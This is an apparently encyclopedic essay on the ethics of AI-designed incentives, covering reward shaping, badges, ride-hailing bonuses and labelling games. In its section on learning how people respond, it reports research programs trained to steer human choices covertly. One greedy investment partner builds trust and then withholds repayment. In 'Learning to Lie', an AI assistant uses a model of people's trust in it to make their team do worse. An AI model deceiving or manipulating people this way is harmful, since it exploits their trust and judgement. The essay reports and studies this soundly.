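# The ethics of AI systems designing incentives that redirect human effort

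## What it means for an AI system to set incentives for people

An incentive is something that one party offers or arranges to give another a new reason to act in a certain way, such as a bonus for working a night shift or a badge in a running app. Employers, governments and parents have long designed incentives, and software now designs some too. It sets the points in some apps, adjusts the pay for some small online tasks and, in a few recent cases, posts a job and pays the person who does it. Writers disagree about whether such incentives are fair cooperation, manipulation or exploitation, and their answers depend a good deal on which arrangement they have in mind.

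### The terms

The word "incentive" took on its modern sense in the early twentieth century. From about 1600 it had referred to whatever incites or arouses a person to action, and Adam Smith never used it, according to a Cato Institute review of *Strings Attached* (2011), a book on the ethics of incentives by the political theorist Ruth Grant. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, Grant traces the modern sense to Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" of factories and to behaviourist psychologists, who hoped to gain social control by rewarding the behaviour they wanted. Critics were already calling incentives dehumanising then, long before software computed them, and piece-rate wages (pay per item produced) set unions against managers.

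Grant defines an incentive narrowly, as an extra benefit that is neither the natural result of an action nor pay that the person deserves. Whoever offers it intends to change what someone would otherwise choose and produce a specific response. This definition excludes ordinary wages, and the Cato reviewer objects that it clashes with everyday usage. The objection is especially strong where software sets the reward, because a program that changes the rate for a task changes the wage itself, and a worker cannot easily tell how much of that rate is compensation and how much is an incentive.

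Gamification is the use of game elements such as points, badges, levels and streaks in activities that are not games. The standard definition comes from a 2011 conference paper by Sebastian Deterding and three co-authors. In *From Game Design Elements to Gamefulness* (2012), Deterding admitted to growing doubts about what a "game design element" could be, since goals, rules and feedback also appear in many things that nobody calls games. The game designer Richard Bartle, in *Gamify* (2014), quotes his own emails from 2002 and 2004 to show that "to gamify" once meant making a game out of something that was not one. It later came to mean using ideas from games to make things that are not games. Fuchs, Fizek and colleagues, in *Rethinking Gamification* (2014), report that the business use probably began with Conundra, a British consultancy that the game designer Nick Pelling founded in 2003,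 and that the word became widespread only from the second half of 2010.

Before machines took over the job, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. Law and von Ahn, in *Human Computation* (2011), describe three astronomers who worked out the path of Halley's Comet in 1758, and a 1938 project that employed more than 450 people unskilled in mathematics. Such workers often followed a sheet that spelled out every step. The phrase "human computation" appeared as early as 1838, but Quinn and Bederson, in a 2011 survey also titled *Human Computation*, trace its modern meaning to Luis von Ahn's 2005 doctoral thesis. In that sense, it means having people carry out steps of a computing task that machines cannot yet do well.

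Quinn and Bederson's definition of human computation also requires that the system direct what participants do. They exclude Wikipedia, whose authors choose which articles to write, because, they argue, a computer free to pick its own tasks would no longer be a computer. This condition matters ethically because it means that people who take part in human computation have given up some say in what they work on.

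One way to recruit people for such work is a game with a purpose, which produces useful data or solutions as people play. Another is crowdwork, in which a requester offers small paid tasks online to a large pool of workers, usually without employing them. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is the best-known marketplace. In *The Future of Crowd Work* (2013), Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues define requesters as "individuals, groups, or organizations", a definition that did not need to include software at the time.

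Each of these arrangements has a system goal, which is the result that the incentive's designer or operator wants. Participants may want something else. Law and von Ahn list quality, budget and time limits as the system's concerns, and the desire to succeed, to learn or to be entertained as the workers'. The operator needs an incentive because satisfying one side's aims doesn't guarantee satisfying the other's.

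### Three ways to get photographs labelled

Photo labelling shows how much the arrangements differ. To learn to recognise a dog, an image-recognition program has traditionally needed many pictures that people have labelled "dog". Law and von Ahn report that the organisers of a 2010 recognition contest supplied 1.2 million training images, and that several paid Mechanical Turk workers had checked each one. Programs now name everyday objects without much help, so a company today would more likely want pictures of less usual subjects, such as damaged kerbs or wheelchair ramps. It could still get them in any of three ways.

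People design every part of a labelling game, including its incentives. In the best-known example, von Ahn's ESP Game, paired strangers earned points when they typed the same word for a picture. Smithsonian Magazine reported that von Ahn planned to share the resulting database with scientists who study how to make computers think more like people. The AI trained on the labels plays no part in setting the incentive and may not exist yet when people play. Players get some entertainment but no money, the operator gets labels it would otherwise have to pay people to produce, and anyone who later searches for images may also benefit. In the abstract of his 2007 talk *Human Computation*, von Ahn asked whether people could play games and "accomplish work without even realizing it". He meant this as a benefit, though a critic could quote the same words as an objection.

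The owner of a pay-setting program chooses a target, such as accurate labels at low cost, and the program adjusts points or bonuses to reach it. Hu, Liu and colleagues, in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018), built such a program for tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. Workers receive a fixed base payment, plus or minus an amount that depends on how well their labels agree with the program's estimate of the correct ones. After each round, the program can change the size of this variable part, and it learns from how the workers respond. It starts with no information about how skilled they are or how burdensome they find the effort, and Hu and colleagues regard the workers as "black-boxes".

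The AI's role is to search for the reward that maximises the value of accurate labels to the data requester, minus a weighted sum of the payments. Hu and colleagues include the cost of effort in their model of a worker, but the program's objective leaves it out, so it matters only through its effect on the labels. The program does not optimise for workers' welfare, though they can still benefit because careful work raises their expected pay.

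An AI agent that hires people also decides what the work is. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, which can include a budget and access to a job marketplace. Suppose a travel company instructs an agent to improve its guide for wheelchair users. The agent finds that the guide lacks pictures of station entrances, writes a task asking someone to photograph an entrance and mark the ramp, offers eight dollars, and pays whoever completes it. Nobody at the company chose the task or the price. The worker earns eight dollars and the company gets a better guide, while the agent gets nothing it could keep or enjoy in any ordinary sense, though it spent the company's money and used some of the worker's time.

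This last arrangement exists, but it is easy to overstate how common it is. RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* mentions photography among the jobs. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of 303 postings there to programming interfaces, but a script written by a person can also use these. In the data for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), 676 of 779 listings label the requester as human, and only 71 of the RentAHuman listings name an agent or bot.

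These arrangements can overlap. A company can put a pay-setting program inside a game, and an agent can fill in a task template that a person wrote. As software takes over more of the design, participants have a harder time finding someone who chose the terms and can explain them.

### What it means to redirect effort

To redirect effort is to get someone to spend time or attention on something that would not otherwise have received it. Grant similarly describes incentives as one way of getting people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. If a tourist is paid eight dollars for a photograph of a station, the payment redirects effort if the tourist crosses the city for the money, but not if they were going to take the picture anyway.

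Whether redirecting people's effort is good or bad depends on what it replaces. According to von Ahn's abstract, people spend billions of hours a year playing computer solitaire, while the Empire State Building took 7 million hours of human work to build and the Panama Canal took 20 million. Players lose little if a labelling game replaces solitaire, but they may be worse off if it replaces sleep or a better-paid job. An operator who measures only labels cannot tell these cases apart, because the label in the database is the same.

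An incentive can change how people do a task as well as whether they do it. Two players who score only when their words match have good reason to type "dog" rather than the name of a rare breed, even if both know it.

### Orders, arguments and tricks

There are other ways to get a photograph labelled. A manager can order an employee to do it, which works because the manager has authority or can punish a refusal. A charity can argue that blind people need descriptions of the pictures on websites. If the argument is sound, it points out a reason that already existed, whereas an incentive adds a new one, because the person could not earn the eight dollars before the offer. A trick works by misleading the person, as when a website presents an optional labelling job as a compulsory security check.

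Real cases can blur these distinctions. Law and von Ahn explain that reCAPTCHA, a test that website visitors solve to prove they are human, also used their answers to correct words in books that text-recognition software had failed to read. Access to the website is a plain incentive, and the security test is genuine, but a visitor who has never heard about the books has no chance to consider that second use. A bonus can also become more like an order once a worker depends on it to pay the rent and the operator can withdraw it at will.

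Grant, in *Ethics and Incentives* (2006), proposes to judge an incentive by its purpose, by whether people respond to it voluntarily and by its effect on the character of those involved. She rejects ranking methods of influence with argument at the top, force at the bottom and incentives somewhere in between, because force can be legitimate and persuasion illegitimate. The Cato review gives two of her examples: a homeowner who legitimately drives out an intruder at gunpoint, and a young man who illegitimately charms a rich widow out of her money.

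Grant argues that incentives look harmless when people think of them as trade, because then all that matters is whether both sides entered freely. In *Rethinking the ethics of incentives* (2015), she instead treats them as a form of power, which leaves room to ask whether an incentive is manipulative or exploitative even when people are free to refuse it. She says in the Russell Sage interview that having a choice is not enough, since mice in a maze can also go left or right. The Cato reviewer thinks she overstates part of this, because people who recognise that wages motivate them can still see their own desire to do a good job. That reply seems right about wages in general, but it applies less clearly to a reward that a program keeps adjusting until the worker's behaviour changes.

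### Three views and where they part

On the collaboration view, a well-designed incentive benefits both participants and the operator by connecting what participants want, such as money, amusement or a worthwhile cause, with what the operator wants. Software that finds more of these connections than people would unaided therefore benefits both.

According to the manipulation view, many of these incentives work by bypassing or misusing people's judgement, for example through habit or through a score that replaces their original reasons for taking part. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but on this view a player can have a legitimate complaint about a game despite enjoying it throughout.

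According to the exploitation view, the operator takes unfair advantage of people by getting something valuable from them for little or no return. This can happen even when they gain from the deal and agree to it.

The three views disagree on four points. The first is whether the incentive leaves people's own aims intact, so that someone who began photographing ramps to help wheelchair users still cares about that after a month of chasing points. The second is pay and conditions, including what the operator owes players who never expected to be paid. The third is consent, especially whether a person's agreement is enough when they know little about the system goal or badly need the money. The fourth is whether it matters that the designer is an AI, given that a human manager could have written the same task and offered the same eight dollars.

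## How a program computes rewards that change what people do

A program that sets incentives uses a description of the choices people face and a score for the results. The score can be based on what participants want or what the operator wants, and the mathematics is much the same in both cases. Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

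### Choices that play out over time

Researchers often describe a series of choices as a Markov decision process. The model lists the states a person can be in, the actions open to them in each state, the chance that an action leads to each possible next state, and the payoff from each step. Those chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there. When the discount factor γ (gamma) is below 1, later payoffs count for less.

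For someone with a to-do list, the state is the set of tasks they have finished. They can do another task or take a break. The effort each task takes is a negative payoff, and any money at the end is a positive one. The long-run value of a state, written V\*(s), is the total payoff a person can expect from that state onwards if they always make the best choice. It is high when they have finished the hard tasks but have not yet received the money.

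People often choose whatever has the best immediate payoff, and so put off unpleasant tasks that would be worth doing. Falk Lieder, Owen Chen, Paul Krueger and Thomas Griffiths proposed a remedy in 2019. Their program works out V\* and awards points that make the best action look best straight away. Such points are pseudo-rewards, meaning tokens that a designer adds to an action's real payoff to make it more or less attractive. For taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, a person receives

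f(s,a,s′) = γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)

points. If we include the real payoff r, the action appears to be worth r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s). The last term is the same for every action available in s, so it can't affect which one looks best. The rest is the payoff now plus the discounted value of everything that follows, which is what a perfect planner would compare. Someone who simply picks the biggest number on the screen therefore makes the same choice as a perfect planner.

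### The shaping theorem

Engineers had already used extra rewards to speed up the training of software, and found that these could backfire. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm reported that a program learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop instead, because it could collect the extra reward again on every lap. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known failures like this to the form of the extra reward, and identified a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and sets the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ at γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Lieder and colleagues use V\* as the potential.

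According to the shaping theorem, extra rewards of this form never change which course of action is best in the long run, whatever potentials the designer picks. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward may make a worse course of action earn the most total reward, unless the designer knows more about the problem.

The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1. Someone who moves from a state with potential 3 to one with potential 10 gains 7 points and loses them by going back, so returning to the same state earns nothing overall. The points along any route add up to the potential at its end minus the potential at its start. If every route ends at a potential of zero, all routes from the same start earn the same number of these points, so the points can't change which route is best.

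Lieder and colleagues conclude that people cannot game these incentives. They contrast the incentives with hourly pay, which can give a worker a reason to invent paperwork.

### Tests with flight routes and to-do lists

Lieder and colleagues first tried the method on Mechanical Turk workers playing a flight-planning game. Players moved an aeroplane between six cities, and each flight made a profit or a loss. After every flight, the round had a one-in-six chance of ending. The best route included losses on the way to a bigger profit, and finding it meant planning four flights ahead.

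The analysis covered 186 people in four groups, and the researchers scored everyone by the true profits and losses. One group saw those amounts unchanged and had a median result of −18.75 points per trial. A second group saw figures that included the optimal points, and its median was +5.00. Points from a rough estimate of V\* also helped, but less.

The last group saw an ad hoc scheme that added 50 points for each flight towards the most valuable city and deducted nothing for flying away from it. Such schemes are easy to write, but this one produced no reliable gain, although it directed people towards the right city. It broke the theorem's condition and made a bad shortcut look better than the best route, even to someone who planned perfectly.

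Players in this first experiment did not know that their figures included points. In a second experiment, with 316 people, the researchers explained the points to players and showed them as stars. One group had to add the stars to the dollar amounts to find the best flight, and did no better than players without stars. For another group, the number of stars already included the dollar payoff, so players only had to follow the larger number. This group's median result was a gain of $0.17 per trial, compared with a loss of $0.73 for players without stars. Explaining the points was evidently not enough to help players who had to do the arithmetic themselves.

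The to-do list studies were closer to ordinary life. In one, 111 people could earn $20 by finishing five writing assignments within ten days. Among those who saw optimal points or the equivalent in virtual dollars, 85.2% finished all five, compared with 56.1% of the others. Giving every task the same number of points made no detectable difference, so the benefit came from calculating the points rather than from simply adding a game. Most of the benefit came from getting people to start. The share who completed a first task rose from about 60% to 87%, and nearly everyone who completed one finished the rest.

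In the final study, the list mixed five tasks from a project worth $20 with five equally demanding tasks from a project worth $1. When a simple scheme gave longer tasks more points, 41.9% of people spent time on the $1 project. With optimal points, 11.1% did. The program gave that project's tasks negative points, partly because workers could have earned more elsewhere on Mechanical Turk in the same time. The points therefore reflected what people gave up, which the pay-setting program of Hu and colleagues leaves out of its objective.

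These results depended on knowing what the participants wanted. The researchers set the goal themselves by paying a bonus, and estimated the effort of each task from an earlier survey of Mechanical Turk workers. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that calculating exact points requires perfect knowledge of a person's preferences. An everyday app would have to ask users for their preferences or guess them, and an AI system might even write the goals itself.

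### The same formula with a platform's values

The theorem allows any potentials, so the values in the formula need not be those of the person who receives the points. Suppose that writing a report gives someone a reward of −5 now, because it takes effort, and 20 later. Browsing a website gives a reward of 2 now, because it is amusing, and nothing later. With γ at 1, the report is worth 15 overall and browsing 2, but browsing looks better to anyone who considers only the first step.

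An app that serves this person would use their own long-run values, which are 15 at the start, 20 once the report is written and 0 after browsing. Writing the report then earns 20 − 15 = 5 points, which offsets the effort, so the step seems worth 0. Browsing earns 0 − 15 = −15 points and seems worth −13, so even a short-sighted person now writes the report.

A platform that makes money when people browse could use different values in the same formula, such as 20 at the start, 20 after browsing and 0 after the report. Writing the report now earns 0 − 20 = −20 points and looks like −25 to the same person. Browsing earns no points and still looks like +2, so the person browses.

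| Points | Choice | First step looks like | What follows looks like | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Report | −5 | +20 | +15 |
| None | Browsing | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| From the person's values | Report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From the person's values | Browsing | −13 | 0 | −13 |
| From the platform's values | Report | −25 | +20 | −5 |
| From the platform's values | Browsing | +2 | −20 | −18 |

Writing the report always comes out 13 ahead of browsing in total, as the theorem requires. With the platform's points, someone who browses loses 20 points at the end, when the potential falls from 20 to zero. A fully far-sighted person who counts the points foresees that loss and writes the report, while a short-sighted person doesn't foresee it and browses instead.

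The guarantee therefore protects only people who look ahead. Many do not, as the unaided players' losses show. Lieder and colleagues' method is useful for that reason, but a platform's points could mislead the same people. The terms "optimal" and "shaped" can apply to an incentive regardless of whose values it serves.

Planning ahead protects people only if the platform eventually takes the points back. Without the final deduction of 20, browsing is worth 2 in total and the report is worth −5, so a perfect planner who cares about points would browse. A badge that nobody can lose may work this way.

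Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several kinds of learning program, points of this form have the same effect as changing the program's starting estimates of what each action is worth. A program that starts with poor estimates can correct them as it learns. If people learn in a similar way, a platform's points might mislead them at first but less as they gain experience. That would help protect someone who faces the same choice every day, but not someone who makes it only once.

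### Learning how people respond

The platform in this example already knows how people will react to points, but a real operator usually has to find out. *Adaptive Incentive Design* (Ratliff and Fiez, 2018) describes a general method for a planner, such as a ride-hailing company, that does not know people's preferences. The planner first works out what it would have everyone do if it could choose for them. It then offers incentives, observes the responses, corrects its estimate of people's preferences and recalculates the incentives.

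Ratliff and Fiez prove that, under certain conditions, people's behaviour converges on what the planner wants. One condition is that the planner knows the general form of people's preferences and only has to estimate its parameters. The procedure is the same whether the planner's objective is revenue or social welfare.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) showed in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* that a program can redirect people's choices without offering more reward for one option than for another. Players repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. A smiley face meant the choice had earned a reward, worth one cent, and a sad face meant it had not. Before each choice, a program decided whether each square would give a reward. Its task was to get people to choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to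 each square over the whole game.

To build this program, Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network on records of 484 people who had played the game under ordinary conditions, so that it could predict each person's next choice. They then used this network as a simulated player and trained a second program, which they call the adversary, against it with reinforcement learning. The adversary earned a reward whenever the simulated player chose the target. The researchers used a simulated player because the adversary needed far more practice than real people could have provided.

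The trained adversary then played against 157 new people. As each person played, the neural network kept track of their choices and rewards, and the adversary used this summary to place the next reward. On average, people chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% one might expect when both squares have the same number of rewards.

In simulated games, the adversary often began by rewarding choices of the target square several times in a row. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where the player was unlikely to find them. When the player strayed, it rewarded the target more often for a while. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go back, so the adversary placed a reward there just after they had left.

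Players always received a reward when they chose a square that held one, but they could not collect rewards on squares they did not choose. An equal number of rewards therefore did not mean an equal chance of finding them, and anyone who checked only the totals would have mistakenly thought the game fair.

The tactics depended on detailed knowledge of how people choose. An adversary trained against people's choices was much less effective against a standard learning algorithm, which chose the target only 55.2% of the time. Simulated people chose the target only 58.1% of the time when the adversary had been trained on the algorithm instead. Records of past behaviour therefore make such a program effective, and large platforms have many of them.

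A program can have some effect even if it doesn't track individuals. In another test, people had to press a key for one kind of picture but not for a rarer kind. Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary to reorder the pictures so that people would make more mistakes, without giving it any information about the person playing. The average number of errors in 350 trials rose from 9.5 to 11.7.

Their third experiment shows how much the adversarial program's behavior depends on its objective. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the program. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the program chose how much to pay back. One version was designed to keep as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, which encouraged people to invest, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

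Another version, labelled FAIR, was designed to equalize the two sides' total earnings. It left a smaller gap in earnings than either the greedy version or a partner that repaid at random. It also began with generous repayments to build trust, but later repaid in proportion to what people invested. If someone invested 10 of their 20 units, for example, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, which left each side with about 20. Dezfouli and colleagues call both versions an "adversary", but note that the same framework can serve cooperative ends or increase social welfare.

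Other researchers have since applied a similar approach to trust between people and AI. In *Learning to Lie*, an AI assistant joined teams of three people answering trivia questions, learned a model of how their trust in it changed, and used the model to make the teams do worse.

These settings are artificial. In the experiment behind the 70% figure, players had no reason to prefer one square to the other apart from the smiley faces. The result shows that a learned schedule can sway a choice between options people don't care about, but it doesn't show how far a schedule could pull them away from something they value.

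### Detecting a reward schedule

If a fair-looking total can hide a biased schedule, anyone checking a platform has to examine the order and timing of the rewards, or their effects. In *Attractor Inversion*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to examine the effects using only records of behaviour. They fit a neural network with only four internal units to people's choices in two of the tasks that Dezfouli and colleagues had used. A network this small is easier to interpret than the one that served as the simulated player.

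The test looks for the network's fixed point, the state it settles into if it keeps receiving the same input. In the two-option game, George and colleagues examined the fixed point for unrewarded choices. It moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to +1.11 under the adversary, crossing zero, which marks indifference on this log-odds scale. They conclude that the adversary changes the whole pattern of a person's responses, not just individual choices. An auditor could calculate this point for each user and flag anyone outside the normal range.

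George and colleagues also found that people's behaviour beforehand predicted how susceptible they would be to the adversary (a correlation of −0.60). The roughly 36% of people who resisted it had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. An operator could use this finding either to protect the most susceptible people or to target them.

Such an audit is difficult in practice because the auditor needs the platform's records and also needs to know how people behave when nobody is steering them. That behaviour is hard to establish if a program has set the platform's rewards from the beginning. The test would probably also flag some helpful incentives, because a good to-do list app changes behaviour too. To tell helpful incentives from harmful ones, an auditor would have to know what the program was optimising.

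### Badges on Stack Overflow

Badges are a simpler, well-studied case. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (2013), by Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, models how people behave on a website that awards a badge after a set number of actions. Each user in the model has a preferred mix of activities, such as asking questions, answering them and voting. The mix also includes a "life-action" for everything the user does away from the site. A user can depart from the preferred mix to get a badge sooner, but gives up some satisfaction by doing so.

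At each point, the model calculates a user's total utility as the value of the badges they already hold, plus the expected utility after their next action, minus a penalty for departing from their preferred mix of actions. It multiplies the expected utility by the chance that the user will still be on the site, so a distant badge counts for less than a close one. The penalty is the squared distance between the actual and preferred mix. If someone who would naturally spend 10% of their actions on voting and 90% off the site changes to 30% and 70%, the penalty is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. A change to 50% and 50% is twice as large, but its penalty is four times as large, at 0.32. Small shifts therefore carry little penalty, and users make larger ones only when a badge is near.

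Anderson and colleagues compared the model with activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between July 2008 and December 2010. They looked at the "Civic Duty" badge, for 300 votes, and the "Electorate" badge, which requires at least 600 votes on questions. Average voting rose in the days before users earned either badge, then fell back almost to its earlier level. Before earning the Electorate badge, users also cast fewer votes on answers, which suggests they switched some of their effort to questions.

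They then considered where a site's designer should set the thresholds for badges to bring users' mix of activities as close as possible to the one the designer wants. The best threshold is often surprisingly high, because a badge stops motivating users once they have earned it. Several badges for the same activity work better when they are spread out and about equally valuable.

Users in this model can always ignore a badge, so adding one never makes them worse off by their own standards. That conclusion assumes the badge is worth something to them, and Anderson and colleagues take its value as given. The designer's objective counts only how close users come to the desired mix. Users weigh the time a badge takes from the rest of their lives, but the designer has no separate reason to keep that time low. A designer could choose a different objective. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions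 to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, develops methods for choosing reachable targets that maximise how much people improve.

Later work suggests that badges steer far fewer people than these averages imply. In *The phantom steering effect in Q&A websites*, Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2022) fitted a model to individual users and found that only about 5–30% of those who earned a badge had changed their behaviour to get it. More than 60% earned it while carrying on at their usual rate. The users who did respond increased their activity dramatically, and many almost stopped once they had the badge. An earlier study, *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020), also found that the effect depends on the type of user.

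Part of the original rise came from the way researchers had lined up users' records, by the day each user earned the badge. People are more likely to cast their 300th vote on a busy day than on a quiet one. Hoernle and colleagues proved that this alignment produces a bump in average activity even if nobody responds to the badge. In their survey of 70 active users, only 24% named badges as a reason for contributing. Operators and critics who rely on averages can therefore easily overestimate an incentive's power.

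### Reminders and driver bonuses

Some companies now use learning programs to decide when and how to prompt people. According to *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), the language-learning company Duolingo bases its notifications on a "sleeping recovering bandit". A bandit algorithm tries several options, records the responses and gradually uses the most effective options more often. In this version, some options are unavailable at times ("sleeping"), and a message that has lost its effect through repetition can regain it after a rest ("recovering"). A reminder offers no reward itself, but it can bring someone back to an app that rewards them with points and badges.

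Ride-hailing companies use machine learning to set financial incentives. *D3-Subsidy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets bonuses for drivers at DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company whose employees co-wrote the paper. When a passenger requests a trip, the company can offer nearby drivers extra money to accept it. The system sets these bonuses to maximise the company's expected revenue while keeping total spending on them below a fixed share of that revenue. A driver's time and effort count in the calculation only insofar as they affect the chance that the driver will complete the trip.

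Calculating a separate bonus for every possible pairing of driver and trip would take too long, so the program chooses one number, λ (lambda), for a whole city and updates it every few minutes. A fixed formula uses λ to set each bonus as a share of the trip's revenue, up to a maximum. The share is (C + 1/λ)/2, where C is the spending limit including a small tolerance. If C is 10%, for example, a λ of 10 gives a bonus of 10%, and a λ of 5 raises it to 15%. Managers can change the target number of rides without retraining the program.

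The program chooses λ by generating a plausible version of the rest of the day based on the day so far, using the kind of model that also produces images from random noise. It then works out which λ would lead to that version. Chen and colleagues trained the program on past records from 133 Brazilian cities because learning by trial and error on a live market could use up the budget.

In a seven-day test in one city in February 2026, the company randomly assigned half of the orders to the new program and half to its existing one. Under the new program, completed rides rose by 1.59%, the total value of trips by 2.06% and drivers' revenue by 2.31%. The existing program already set bonuses automatically, so these modest gains don't measure the full effect of bonuses on what drivers do.

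The formula treats drivers in the same circumstances alike. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave out drivers' identities, partly because highly personalised bonuses can raise concerns about fairness. Their program therefore has much less information about each person than the adversary in the two-squares game had. Personalisation is technically possible, and other researchers have proposed bonuses that depend on how each driver is likely to respond.

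DiDi has also used reinforcement learning to decide which driver gets which trip. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a system that learns the long-run value of having a driver in a given place at a given time, much as V\* measures the value of a state. A conventional program then uses these values to match drivers with passengers. Drivers' income rose by about 1.3% in a two-week test across five cities, though there was no gain or a slight loss in the smallest markets.

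Bonuses can also influence where drivers wait. *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (2026) presents a method that computes bonuses for different locations, using a model of how drivers will respond and how the company will then match them with passengers. The paper compares this method with simpler rules, such as calculating bonuses in a single pass from local shortages. It limits the main computations to two minutes because a real platform would have to act quickly.

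## The view that AI-designed games are collaboration

People who see designed incentives as collaboration usually begin with online games in which players do useful work without pay and come back the next day to do more. These games support their view better than the case of DiDi's drivers, who take a trip because the company pays them for it. The games show how well an incentive can serve both sides, but people designed almost every part of them, so it takes a further argument to show that an AI system would design an incentive equally well.

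### The ESP Game

When Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish launched the ESP Game in August 2003, software could not reliably identify what was in a photograph, and search engines relied mostly on the text around it. Labeling images by hand was tedious, and paying people to do it was expensive. Their paper, *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), proposed collecting the labels from people as they played.

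The game's server pairs each player with a stranger and shows both the same picture. They cannot communicate, and each can type as many guesses as they like. Once both have typed the same word, they earn points, the word becomes a label for the picture, and the next picture appears. They can skip a picture only if both choose to. A round lasts two and a half minutes, and a pair that matches on 15 pictures gets a large bonus.

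The first pair to see a photograph of a dog will probably match on "dog". The next pair sees "dog" on a list of taboo words that neither may type, so they have to match on another word, such as "leash". The list can grow to six words. When pairs keep skipping a picture, the server retires it for several months.

The instructions don't mention describing the picture. Players only have to "think like each other", but the picture is all they have in common, so a word for something in it is the best guess. If half of all players would type "dog" at some point and one in ten thousand would type "teapot", typing "dog" is far more likely to produce a match. A player who cares only about points therefore does best by giving an accurate label, even though nobody checks the answers.

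This works only while most other people play honestly. If a popular website persuaded everyone to type "a" for every picture, "a" would become the best guess. Von Ahn and Dabbish planned for cheating. The server starts games only every 30 seconds, which stops friends from getting paired by logging in together. A sudden fall in the time pairs take to match would reveal a mass scheme, and the server could then pair people with recordings of earlier games, where typing "a" would fail. The operator can also require several pairs to agree on a word before accepting it.

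In its first four months, the game attracted 13,630 people, who produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. More than 80% of them played on more than one day. Pairs produced an average of 3.89 labels a minute, so if two people were present for every label, players spent an average of about 48 minutes each on the game. However, 33 people played for more than 50 hours. When 15 people who had never played looked at the first six labels for each of 20 pictures, they judged 85% of the words useful for describing the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and fewer than 2% irrelevant.

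Von Ahn and Dabbish compared their approach with the Open Mind Initiative, which asked volunteers to teach facts to computers. They expected the whole web to be labeled "because people want to play our game", not because people would volunteer to do it.

In *Games with a Purpose*, the journalist Emily Sohn reported that the ESP Game had collected more than 20 million labels and that Google had made its own version. She wrote that players don't know they are helping, but she did know, and the game appealed to her more because of it. She found it hard to stop and played when she should have been working, but she felt no guilt because every match was useful to someone. A defender of the collaboration view can cite her pleasure and sense of purpose, though her employer might object that the game kept her from her work.

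The game used ranks as well as entertainment to keep people playing. *Doing Useful Work Using Games* (Star, 2014) reviews data on 200,000 players. About 42% had scores within a few points of the threshold for a rank, although such scores make up less than 2% of the possible range. Star infers that many people kept playing just to reach the next rank. Defenders can reply that chasing a rank is an ordinary pleasure of games, but the designer added it to get more labels.

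Honest labels can also be uninformative. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic argue that the scoring encourages obvious words, which a language model could often have predicted from the labels a picture already had. Taboo words reduce this problem but don't remove it, since "canine" is of little use to a search engine that already has "dog". Some of the players' effort therefore earned points but added very little useful information.

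Von Ahn's next game, Peekaboom, collected the locations of objects in pictures. One player saw a picture and a word, and clicked to reveal small areas of the picture to a partner, who had to guess the word. If the word was "dog", revealing only the dog was the quickest way to get the partner to type it, so here too players won by supplying what the researchers needed, in this case clicks that showed which part of the picture the dog occupied.

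### Games whose players share the purpose

Many players of the ESP Game had no particular interest in image search. The collaboration view is easier to defend for Foldit, a game about proteins, because its players know what the work is for and often care about it. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules, and the shape a chain folds into largely determines what the protein does.

The idea for Foldit came partly from the people who now play it. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, the biochemist recalls that his laboratory had asked volunteers to run a protein-folding program on their home computers, with a screen saver that showed its attempts. Volunteers began writing in to say that they could fold the proteins better than the computer. Baker mentioned this to a computer scientist, and they decided to turn the task into a game.

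Foldit players pull, twist and shake a protein on the screen, and their score reflects how physically plausible the result is. In 2011 they worked on an enzyme from a retrovirus, the family of viruses that includes HIV, after scientists had tried a wide range of methods and failed to determine its structure. The players found a good solution within three weeks, according to Scientific American's *Online Gamers Help Solve Protein Structure*, and the scientists refined it into a complete structure.

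Players later designed proteins from scratch. The review *Recent advances in de novo protein design* reports that they produced more than ten million models. Foldit's developers made and tested 146 of the best designs, and 56 folded well. *Drugit* (2025) describes a drug-design version of the game in which players suggested several thousand molecules over ten rounds. Researchers made some of them, and one bound to the target protein as its player had intended.

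Foldit players have also been correcting published protein structures. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures, contains many errors, and AI programs that predict structures learn from it. Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, gave players 58 poor-quality structures, then ran an automated correction program on both the originals and the players' versions. In 43 cases, starting from the player's version gave a better overall structure. The fit to the experimental data showed no clear trend, improving significantly in four cases and worsening significantly in four.

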